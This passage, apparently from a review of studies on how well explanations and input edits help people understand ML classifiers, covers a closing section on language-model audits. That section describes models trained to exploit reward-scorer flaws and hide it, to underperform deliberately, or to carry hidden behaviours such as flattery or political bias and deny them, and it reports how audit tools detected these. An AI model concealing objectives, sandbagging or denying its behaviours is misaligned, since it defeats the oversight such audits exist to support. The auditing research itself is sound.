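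The static group read a report containing all the explanations. The interactive group clicked on questions, and the answers appeared in a chat window. Participants could ask:

- which attributes mattered most, which mattered least, and how strongly each one counted
- which changes would switch the prediction
- which conditions would keep it the same
- what would happen if one attribute changed and the others did not
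- how common the different values of an attribute were in the data

Participants did not type their questions, so the system could not misinterpret them. For the what-if question, participants chose only an attribute, and the system listed new values that would change the prediction, such as a major investment gain. One click could therefore replace several edits, but participants could not test their own combinations of attributes.

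The researchers analyzed 107 participants, 54 in the static group and 53 in the interactive group. They scored the final test with a model that allows for the difficulty of each item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is a person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If everyone answers the same items, people with the same number of correct answers get the same estimate of θ, so the adjustment should have little effect on the ranking.

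Mindlin and colleagues do not give an effect size, but it follows from their test statistic, U = 1,003. There are 54 × 53 = 2,862 ways to pair a static participant with an interactive one. U counts the pairs in which the static participant scored higher, with ties counting as half. The rank-biserial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is then

1 − 2 × 1,003 / 2,862 ≈ 0.30

The interactive participant scored higher in about 65% of the pairs, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 75%. If the scores were normally distributed, the advantage would be about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

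The reported p-value of .004 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about .008, which is still fairly strong evidence. The interactive group seems to have started slightly ahead, in about 54% of pairs, but that difference was far from significant and too small to explain the later difference.

A greater concern is that Mindlin and colleagues excluded almost half of the people they recruited. Some had rushed, failed attention checks or not finished. Others had justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", a random attribute that the explanations always described as the least important. This last rule removes people for failing to learn, so if more people in one group made that mistake, that group would look better than it was. The researchers do not report how many people they excluded from each group for this reason.

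The profiles participants studied were altered versions of those in the final test, so they could answer correctly by remembering what the model had predicted for a similar person. Both groups could do this, but the result may not hold for profiles unlike the ones they had studied.

During the learning phase, the groups did not differ significantly in their predictions for the altered profiles. The advantage appeared only in the final test, perhaps because asking questions helped people remember the answers. The earlier predictions may also have been too easy to reveal a difference, since participants had just seen the output for an almost identical profile. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model or how confident they were in their final predictions.

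### Choice, pacing or less reading?

The interactive group's advantage could have come from choosing its explanations, seeing them one at a time, or being able to skip the rest.

The report may have been too long, since it contained every available answer, including those about attributes that didn't interest the reader. However, the people who improved most asked more questions, which is some evidence against this explanation. That finding comes from an exploratory comparison of 15 people who gained at least three points with 15 who gained nothing or got worse. It is inconclusive because more motivated people may have both asked more and learned more. A better test would give another group a short report containing only the most requested answers.

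Mindlin and colleagues suggest that deciding what to ask makes people think harder. This is plausible, but they leave open which part of the interaction helped. They did not include a group that saw the full report one answer at a time in a fixed order, which would test pacing, or a yoked group that saw another person's questions and the answers to them, which would test choice.

The order of the questions may also matter. People who improved most typically asked about the most important attributes before asking what-if questions, while those who improved least were more likely to begin with what-if questions. An editing tool could therefore show important words first, though the evidence for this is weak because nobody was assigned an order. Both groups rated the what-if answers as the least useful, even though the people who improved most had asked for them more often.

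Time is another possible explanation, because Mindlin and colleagues do not report how long each group spent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, controlled for time in an experiment with 60 people. Two groups each discussed explanations of an image classifier with a different chatbot. A third group read about the explanations for 15 minutes, the average length of the conversations. Before and after, everyone tried to pick the most accurate of three classifiers from explanations of the classifiers' predictions. The change in participants' accuracy differed significantly between the groups (p = .007), and the group with the researchers' own chatbot did best.

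Extra time alone evidently did not cause that gain. But the chatbots could give people information that the reading material lacked, so the experiment does not show that choosing questions caused it. Picking a classifier is also a different task from predicting its output.

### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a chatbot

In the income experiment, only the interactive group could choose what to read. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared chatbots with a dashboard that also offered a choice. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then again after seeing an AI system's recommendation. The system was right 70% of the time.

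One group saw only the recommendation. The other four also got explanations, each through a different interface: a dashboard with tabs, a chatbot with buttons, a similar chatbot that highlighted attributes the person had named as important, or a chatbot run by a large language model. All four interfaces offered the same five explanation methods. One was a what-if tool, essentially a form of editing, in which people entered new values for an applicant and saw the prediction.

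On questionnaires, people with the button chatbots did not report significantly better understanding than people with the dashboard. For what they call an objective measure, He et al. compared the three attributes each person named as most important to their decision with a ranking of the attributes by their importance in the model. On this measure, the group with the language model did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations. The researchers conclude that their hypothesis of better understanding was not supported, although their abstract says that a conversational interface can improve understanding.

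The objective measure is a poor test of understanding because participants report what influenced them rather than what influenced the model. Someone who knew that the model relied on income, but thought it shouldn't, would score badly. The measure can also be lenient. On one common version of the score, naming the fourth, fifth and sixth most important of the 11 attributes scores 0.71 out of 1, while random choices average 0.59.

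People with the dashboard or a button chatbot rated the system as more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. Ratings on this trust scale did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the chatbots, and there was no significant effect on either of the other two trust scales.

**Reliance.** The most revealing cases are those in which a person's first answer differed from the recommendation:

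| Explanations | Final accuracy | Switched when the AI was right | Kept their answer when the AI was wrong | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Button chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Button chatbot with guidance | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| Language-model chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

Every group with explanations gave up correct answers significantly more often than the group without them. The group without explanations also saw the recommendations, so the difference comes from the explanations and how people received them. The language-model group, which He and colleagues added as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, kept significantly fewer correct answers than the dashboard group. The differences in final accuracy were not significant (p = .059).

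The language-model group took almost three times as long as the group without explanations but was no more accurate, so spending more time with a model does not necessarily improve decisions.

These results are compatible with Mindlin and colleagues' finding. People may benefit from choosing explanations one at a time, whether through tabs or in a chat, which would explain why a dialogue beat a fixed report but not a dashboard. The experiment by He and colleagues cannot confirm this because participants were not asked to predict the model's output.

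### Testing whether people can find a model's errors

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, published in May 2026, proposes testing whether people can identify where a model goes wrong. The researchers deliberately trained a model of hourly bicycle rentals on too little data, and it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong wind. They also trained a better model on the full dataset and looked for the ranges of temperature, wind and other attributes where the two models' predictions differed most.

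Participants practiced on 16 cases, half of which the weaker model predicted badly. Everyone saw graphs of how each attribute affected the prediction. One group could ask a language-model assistant about them, and the other had a fixed list of questions and answers. Participants then predicted rentals for new cases without either form of assistance. They also answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it made large errors. Preliminary results from 42 people were:

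| Measure | Assistant | Fixed answers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | – |
| Questions about the model | 50% | 47% | 20% |
| Questions about its errors | 34% | 31% | 17% |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. The researchers do not expect a much larger sample to change this, but their data do not justify that expectation. On the questions about the model, the 95% interval runs from the assistant group scoring about 9 points lower to 15 points higher.

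Both groups predicted rentals more accurately than the model, whose average error was 120.6. Common sense may explain this, because most people know that strong wind discourages cycling. The questions about errors are more specific to the model, though common sense could help there too. For the full study, the researchers plan to add a group without assistance, vary whether people see the graphs and feedback, and use a more realistic share of errors.

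The approach could work for text. An experimenter could train one hotel-review classifier on a small sample and another on the full collection, then ask people which words the weaker one handles badly. Editing reviews would be a natural way to find out, and a correct answer would help someone decide when to overrule the classifier.

### Questions about text classifiers

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts TalkToModel to text classifiers. Users can ask about models that detect offensive tweets, answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, or classify the purpose of a remark in a conversation. They can ask for the words that most influenced a prediction, similar examples, or an edited text that flips the prediction. They can also explore what-if questions freely by entering their own text and seeing the model's output.

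The simulation study had only six participants, four of whom were among the paper's authors. Each received nine texts and saw explanations in random order until they were ready to guess the model's label. Accuracy was 94.7% when the explanations included a written reason for the prediction, 91.4% with highlighted words and 85.0% with a changed text. The differences mean little because these percentages could come from very few guesses, such as 18 correct out of 19 for the highest and 17 out of 20 for the lowest.

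The high scores are hard to interpret because participants saw explanations of the same prediction they had to guess, which leaked information about the answer. The written reasons came from a separate language model that was given the classifier's label and told to explain it.

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that people predicted more reliably from a dialogue than from single explanations. Participants usually looked at three or four explanations before guessing, which shows that they wanted more than one. But no group had to guess after seeing only one, so the study doesn't show that the additional explanations made guesses more accurate.

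In a separate study, ten students rated the changed texts as helpful in only 27% of their ratings, the lowest share for any function. The software often failed to find a change that flipped the label. This is a disadvantage of leaving the edit to the software, since a user with an editing box could have tried something else.

### What-if questions on their own

Only Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested what-if questions separately. The other experiments tested dialogue as a whole:

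| Experiment | Main comparison | Role of what-if questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lim, Dey and Avrahami | Different kinds of question | Tested separately |
| Slack and colleagues | Dialogue and dashboard | One of many functions |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Dialogue and static report | Answers available to both groups |
| He and colleagues | Chatbots, dashboard and no explanation | Available in every explanation group |
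| *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* | Chatbot and fixed answers | Not tested separately |
| Feldhus and colleagues | Types of explanation within a dialogue | Available in the system, but not among the explanations tested |

An experiment on text could compare free editing with what-if questions. One group would edit hotel reviews themselves, while another would ask questions such as "What if the guest hadn't mentioned family?" and let software make the change. The software should show the edited review along with the new probability, because there are many ways to remove a mention of family. If the classifier responds differently to "we" and "my friends and I", people need to know which wording the software used.

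## Judging what the results say about explanation methods

Suppose an experiment finds that people who can edit hotel reviews learn no more about a classifier when they also see highlighted words. That finding alone doesn't make the highlights worthless. It has at least four possible causes, and further results could tell them apart:

| Why the explanation added nothing | Further result that would confirm it |
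|---|---|
| It contains no usable information | A program that learns from the explanations predicts the classifier no better than one that learns without them |
| Editing already supplies the same information | The explanation helps people who can't edit, and helps editors who have only a few edits |
| It describes single predictions, but the test is about general patterns | The explanation helps with the review it describes, and a summary of many such explanations helps with new reviews |
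| The experiment was too weak to show a benefit | A larger or more sensitive experiment finds one |

Several of these can be true at once, and two explanations in the same experiment can fail for different reasons.

### Explanations without usable information

Before recruiting participants, an experimenter can check whether an explanation contains usable information by training a program to stand in for them, as in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. In one task, the program had to predict whether raising a feature's value would raise a model's output. The researchers used different models across the examples, so the program had to learn to interpret explanations rather than memorize one model's behavior. When the programs did clearly better with one explanation than with another, people also did better with it.

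A program doesn't get tired or forget, so a high score shows only that the explanation contains the information, not that people can use it. A low score is better evidence, provided the program was capable of using the explanation. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied the method to fraud detection, where an earlier experiment with people had found no significant difference between three kinds of explanation. That experiment had little statistical power, but the programs' results generally agreed with it, which makes it less likely that the small sample had hidden a large difference.

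Integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, also have a mathematical weakness. For models as flexible as neural networks, no rule that uses only their scores can guarantee better results than random guessing about how the output responds to a change in a feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for attribution methods that meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. Also, when a model simply adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's score must depend only on that feature's contribution.

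A small example shows why. Take two models with a single feature x, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so x gets a score of 1 in each. But raising x to 1.1 increases the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.88. A user could tell the models apart with this one edit, but not from the scores alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all tests. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

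The theorem isn't conclusive for highlighted words, because it concerns features that can take many values, whereas a word that someone deletes is either present or absent. In the hotel-review experiment, integrated gradients helped people edit while the highlights were visible, so those highlights must have contained some useful information.

### Information that people can't use

An explanation can also contain information that a program could use but most people can't. The experiment by Baer and colleagues tested this by controlling how accurate the highlights were. Its 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves, and the highlighted area covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that determined the class:

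| Share of the relevant stretch highlighted | Average accuracy | People who described the pattern correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The fall of 8.1 points between 85% and 70% was significant (p = .006). Below 70%, accuracy hardly changed, because it was already close to chance. Nobody in the two lowest groups got more than 75% of the predictions right. Less accurate highlights mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly worse at predicting.

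Even the least accurate highlights covered more than half of the relevant stretch. A program that learned to look at the highlighted area and a little to either side would probably have scored well above 52.5%. If so, the highlights contained useful information that people failed to extract. When asked what the AI used, 23 participants described only the highlighting, not the curve underneath.

The experiment had no group without highlights, so we can't tell whether the poor highlights misled people or just didn't help them. Participants also couldn't edit the curves. If they could have flattened the highlighted part and seen that the predicted class stayed the same, they might have realized that the highlights were in the wrong place.

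### When editing supplies the same information

LIME calculates its scores from a model's outputs alone, so anyone with enough queries could reproduce them. Software can also approximate a gradient by adjusting each input number slightly and recording how the output changes. In principle, query access can therefore replace either explanation. Whether it does in practice depends on how many queries a person makes and how well they choose them.

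An experimenter could test this directly by allowing 3, 10 or 30 edits per review and showing highlights to half of the people at each level. If highlights helped people with 3 edits but not those with 30, editing would be a substitute for highlights. If the benefit stayed the same or grew, the highlights would be giving people information they don't discover by editing, or helping them edit better.

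An easier check would use the logs. One program could learn to predict the classifier's outputs from the edits and outputs that each participant saw, and another from the same logs plus the highlights. If both did equally well, and a program given only the original reviews and highlights did better than one given the reviews alone, the highlights would be informative but would add nothing to what the edits and outputs already showed.

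Redundancy does not explain LIME's failure with the hotel reviews well. People who could edit but had no explanation flipped only about one test review in eight, so editing had not taught them all they needed to know. Redundancy more plausibly explains why word deletion did not improve decisions about biographies, since the classifier was linear and the highlights already showed its largest weights.

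### Comparing inputs and outputs without an explanation

People can learn a lot about a model from seeing its outputs for well-arranged inputs, even without editing them. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared two advanced explanations with such a display. The classifier sorted pictures of two imaginary animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differed in the position of their legs. The researchers designed the training pictures so that the classifier also relied on the animals' color and, to a lesser extent, on the shape of their blocks. It made no systematic use of the background or the animals' posture.

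The simple display was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". A second group saw counterfactual explanations, in which software gradually altered a picture to change the prediction. A third saw concept-based explanations, which grouped pictures by patterns in the network's internal activity and highlighted the areas involved. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The researchers recruited 240 people and analyzed 192:

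| Share of correct answers | Simple grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Color | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |

The simple grid clearly beat the concept-based explanations. On every attribute, people who saw the concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests the concepts misled them. For example, more than 80% of this group wrongly called the background relevant.

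Counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the grid overall (p = .44). If each person's five answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 2 points worse to 9 points better, so the study could have missed a useful gain. On individual attributes, counterfactuals helped people recognize that leg position and color mattered, but made them worse at dismissing the background. These three differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, although the researchers had not planned to test attributes separately.

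The exclusions may have made both the counterfactual and concept explanations look better than they were. After reading participants' written answers, the researchers removed people who had copied and pasted text or seriously misunderstood the instructions. They removed 9 of the 80 people who saw the grid, 18 of 80 who saw counterfactuals and 21 of 80 who saw concepts. If an explanation caused some of the confusion, its results leave out the people it helped least.

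This study shows that an explanation should at least do better than a good display of inputs and outputs, which takes almost no effort to produce. It doesn't show what editing would have added, because participants couldn't edit pictures and didn't have to predict outputs.

### The wrong kind of information

An accurate explanation can still answer a different question from the one being tested. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) used simulated users to find out which explanations suit which tasks. For counterfactual simulation, the best explanations captured the main trend in a model's behavior and left out small local variations. For forward simulation, explanations that followed the model closely worked as well as those that used few features, but under time pressure the ones with few features worked better.

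The hotel-review results for integrated gradients and the student model's highlights fit this reading. Both methods lost much of their benefit on new reviews, as one would expect if people could not generalize from single predictions, while the list of general cue words kept most of its benefit.

LIME doesn't fit this pattern, because it showed no sign of helping even with the review it described. To find out whether its format was still part of the problem, an experimenter could run LIME on thousands of reviews, average each word's scores and give people the 20 strongest words for each class. If that list worked about as well as the student model's, LIME's scores would be useful but presented in an unhelpful form; otherwise, the problem would be the scores themselves.

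The two lists should be equally long and contain equally familiar words. Otherwise one list could do better just because it was easier to remember.

### Tests that are too weak

A difference that isn't significant can mean a useless explanation or a small experiment. Researchers can often tell these apart by adding the further test that Baer and colleagues used, which asks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. For the benefit of an explanation, the two tests together give four possible results:

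| Is there a significant benefit? | Can the data rule out a benefit large enough to matter? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The explanation helps, perhaps by enough to matter |
| Yes | Yes | It helps, but too little to matter |
| No | Yes | It has no benefit worth having |
| No | No | The experiment can't tell |

Only the third result justifies saying that an explanation adds nothing of practical value, and it requires a large sample. With about 50 people per group, Baer and colleagues expected an 89% chance of ruling out a 10-point difference if the true difference was zero. An 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point gain would require about 245 people per group, assuming 30 test items and a standard deviation of 10 points in people's underlying accuracy.

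Results are also easier to interpret when an experiment includes an explanation that is known to work. In the hotel-review experiment, the cue words clearly helped people on the editing test, which shows that the test could detect a benefit. No explanation improved scores on the simulation test, so the classifier may have been too hard to predict after 20 reviews, whatever people had learned. An experimenter could check this by giving one group an unusually thorough lesson on the classifier. If that group also scored near chance, the test would need changing before anyone drew conclusions about explanations from it.

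The most likely reason for LIME's result on the editing test is that its highlights, at the settings Arora and colleagues used, contained little that people could use to manipulate BERT. A weak experiment doesn't explain the result well, because the data made a gain of more than about three points unlikely. Redundancy and the focus on single predictions don't explain it well either. Integrated gradients could still have a modest lasting benefit.

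### When queries are scarce

Many people can't explore a model freely. A rejected loan applicant usually gets one decision and can't submit twenty altered applications. A company may charge for each query, or a model may take hours to run. In these cases an explanation only has to help more than the few queries a person can make, even if unlimited editing would help more.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, calculated how many fewer queries it takes to reconstruct a model when each query also returns a gradient. For a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single explanation reveals everything except any constant term. For a neural network with d inputs and one layer of h hidden units, the number of queries grows roughly as h log h with gradients and at least as fast as d ×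 h with outputs alone, so gradients reduce it by roughly a factor of d. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, reports that a copy of a handwritten-digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

An auditor usually has a narrower question, such as whether a model's decisions depend on gender. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) compared ways of answering it. Without explanations, an auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature of interest until a pair gets different outputs. If the feature changes the output in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. Someone testing whether "my family and I" ever changes a hotel-review classifier's label would face the same problem.

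For a linear classifier, one counterfactual explanation is enough if it gives the closest input with a different output. Suppose an applicant has three attributes, a, b and c, and a lender approves the application when 3a + 4b − 10 is positive, so c has no weight. An applicant with a = 0, b = 0 and c = 7 scores −10. The smallest change that would get this applicant approved is to raise a by just over 1.2 and b by just over 1.6. These changes are in the same ratio as the weights, 3 to 4, and c stays the same, so an auditor can see at once that c doesn't matter. This method would not work exactly for text, because a word can't be added 1.2 times.

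Other explanations save fewer queries. An anchor, which describes a region around an input where the output stays the same, may in the worst case reveal nothing beyond the prediction. But with typical anchors, Yadav and colleagues needed fewer than half as many queries to learn a linear model of people's incomes. For decision trees, their explanations listed the conditions leading to each prediction. On one set of credit records, they needed an average of 54 queries with these explanations to find out whether the model used a person's sex, compared with 905 with random testing.

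All of this assumes that the explanations are honest. If the company that owns a model might lie about an anchor, the auditor has to check it. Yadav and colleagues' bound puts the number of inputs needed to estimate an anchor's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence at about 18,000, far more than the 300 pairs needed without any explanation. Owners also have a reason to refuse explanations, because the information that helps an auditor also helps competitors copy the model.

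Even a user with free access to a model can need an impractical number of queries. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a specific question by evaluating the model repeatedly, and they calculated how many evaluations a guarantee requires. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing some features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting this after five evaluations. For ten features that may act together, detecting it takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. The few edits people make to a review can test one suspicion, but they are too few to search for an unknown combination of words.

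These savings apply to algorithms that use every number in an explanation. A person can't absorb a list of several thousand weights, so the benefit for people will be smaller. The experiment with 3, 10 or 30 edits would measure that benefit.

### Large language models

For a large language model, editing the input means changing the prompt. Comparing this with static explanations still makes sense, but the experiment is harder to run because the output can be any text instead of one of two labels, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Some behaviors also appear only in rare situations that a user may never think to try.

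The best-known experiments are audits, in which people or programs look for something a model's developers have hidden. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams with different access to investigate a language model with a secret objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. With so few teams, differences in access are hard to separate from differences in skill. In another 2025 audit, the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

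People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses a program as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behavior. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool:

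| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many samples of what the model expects users to write | 53.2% |
| Chat and many answers that begin with words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat and "honesty steering", which alters the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools were all prompting techniques for which a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded only 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than with chat alone. The improvement came from having a larger and more varied set of inputs.

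The five interpretability tools, which examine or change a model's internal activity, had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations and had the same milder training. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Averaged over all the models, the five tools were about as good as chat alone, largely because honesty steering lowered their average. The other four would average about three points better than chat.

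None of these audits is a human simulation test, in which people predict a model's answers to new prompts. In both AuditBench and the 2025 experiment, the task was to name a hidden behavior, and in AuditBench the investigator was a program. A person could identify a model's habit of flattery but fail to predict its next answer, or predict most of its answers without noticing a rare bias.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* did test simulation, and found that a language model's explanations helped both people and other language models predict its answers. When language models made the predictions, the average gain was about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Before seeing explanations, the weaker model scored as low as 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no question, which is worse than random guessing, probably because it could decline to guess. Some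 of its gain may therefore come from declining less often.

Participants in that study could not ask the model their own questions. In an experiment more like the hotel review study, one group would prompt the model freely while another read its explanations, and then both groups would predict its answers to new questions. Because the model's answers vary, the interface should run each prompt several times and show how often each answer occurs.

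### Using explanations to choose edits

Checking an idea about a model is often easier than thinking of the right one. An explanation can therefore be useful even if it's unreliable, as long as people treat it as a suggestion and test it by editing the input.

Some of the models in AuditBench, for example, were unusually skeptical of laws to regulate AI. In one version, the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often name. The investigator saw features related to AI regulation and criticism of government, then confirmed the bias by asking the model about AI policy. Interpretability was not the only way to get the idea, however, since the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with two of the tools that generated many prompts.

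Bad suggestions hinder an investigation. Models under honesty steering often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads. Another tool supplied summaries of automated conversations with the model. Investigators that read them sent the model only about a third as many prompts of their own and missed behaviors they would normally have found. People may be just as easy to distract, which could partly explain why following LIME's highlights did not help with the hotel reviews.

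A single edit may also fail to show that an explanation's suggestion is wrong. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, the counterfactual pictures changed the background slightly, although the classifier made no systematic use of it. Of the 21 people who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. Changing the background of one picture would not necessarily have corrected them, because it typically changed the classifier's output by 0.52 in log-odds, almost as much as the 0.58 for changing the shape of the blocks, which did matter. Changing the shape tended to push the output in a consistent direction, while changing the background raised it in some pictures and lowered it in others.

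An editing tool should make it easy to repeat a change in different texts. Someone who suspects that "my family" raises the probability of "fake" could add the phrase to five reviews and see whether the probability rises each time, since a two-point rise in one review could depend on the rest of that review.

To find out whether highlights help, an experimenter could give one group of editors accurate highlights, another group highlights on words that hardly affect the classifier, and a third group none. The experimenter could then use the logs to measure how soon each group found an influential word and how many edits people with false highlights wasted before they gave up on them. If accurate highlights save more edits than false ones waste, highlights that are right at least half of the time are worth showing from the start. Otherwise, people should make a few edits of their own before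 the highlights appear.
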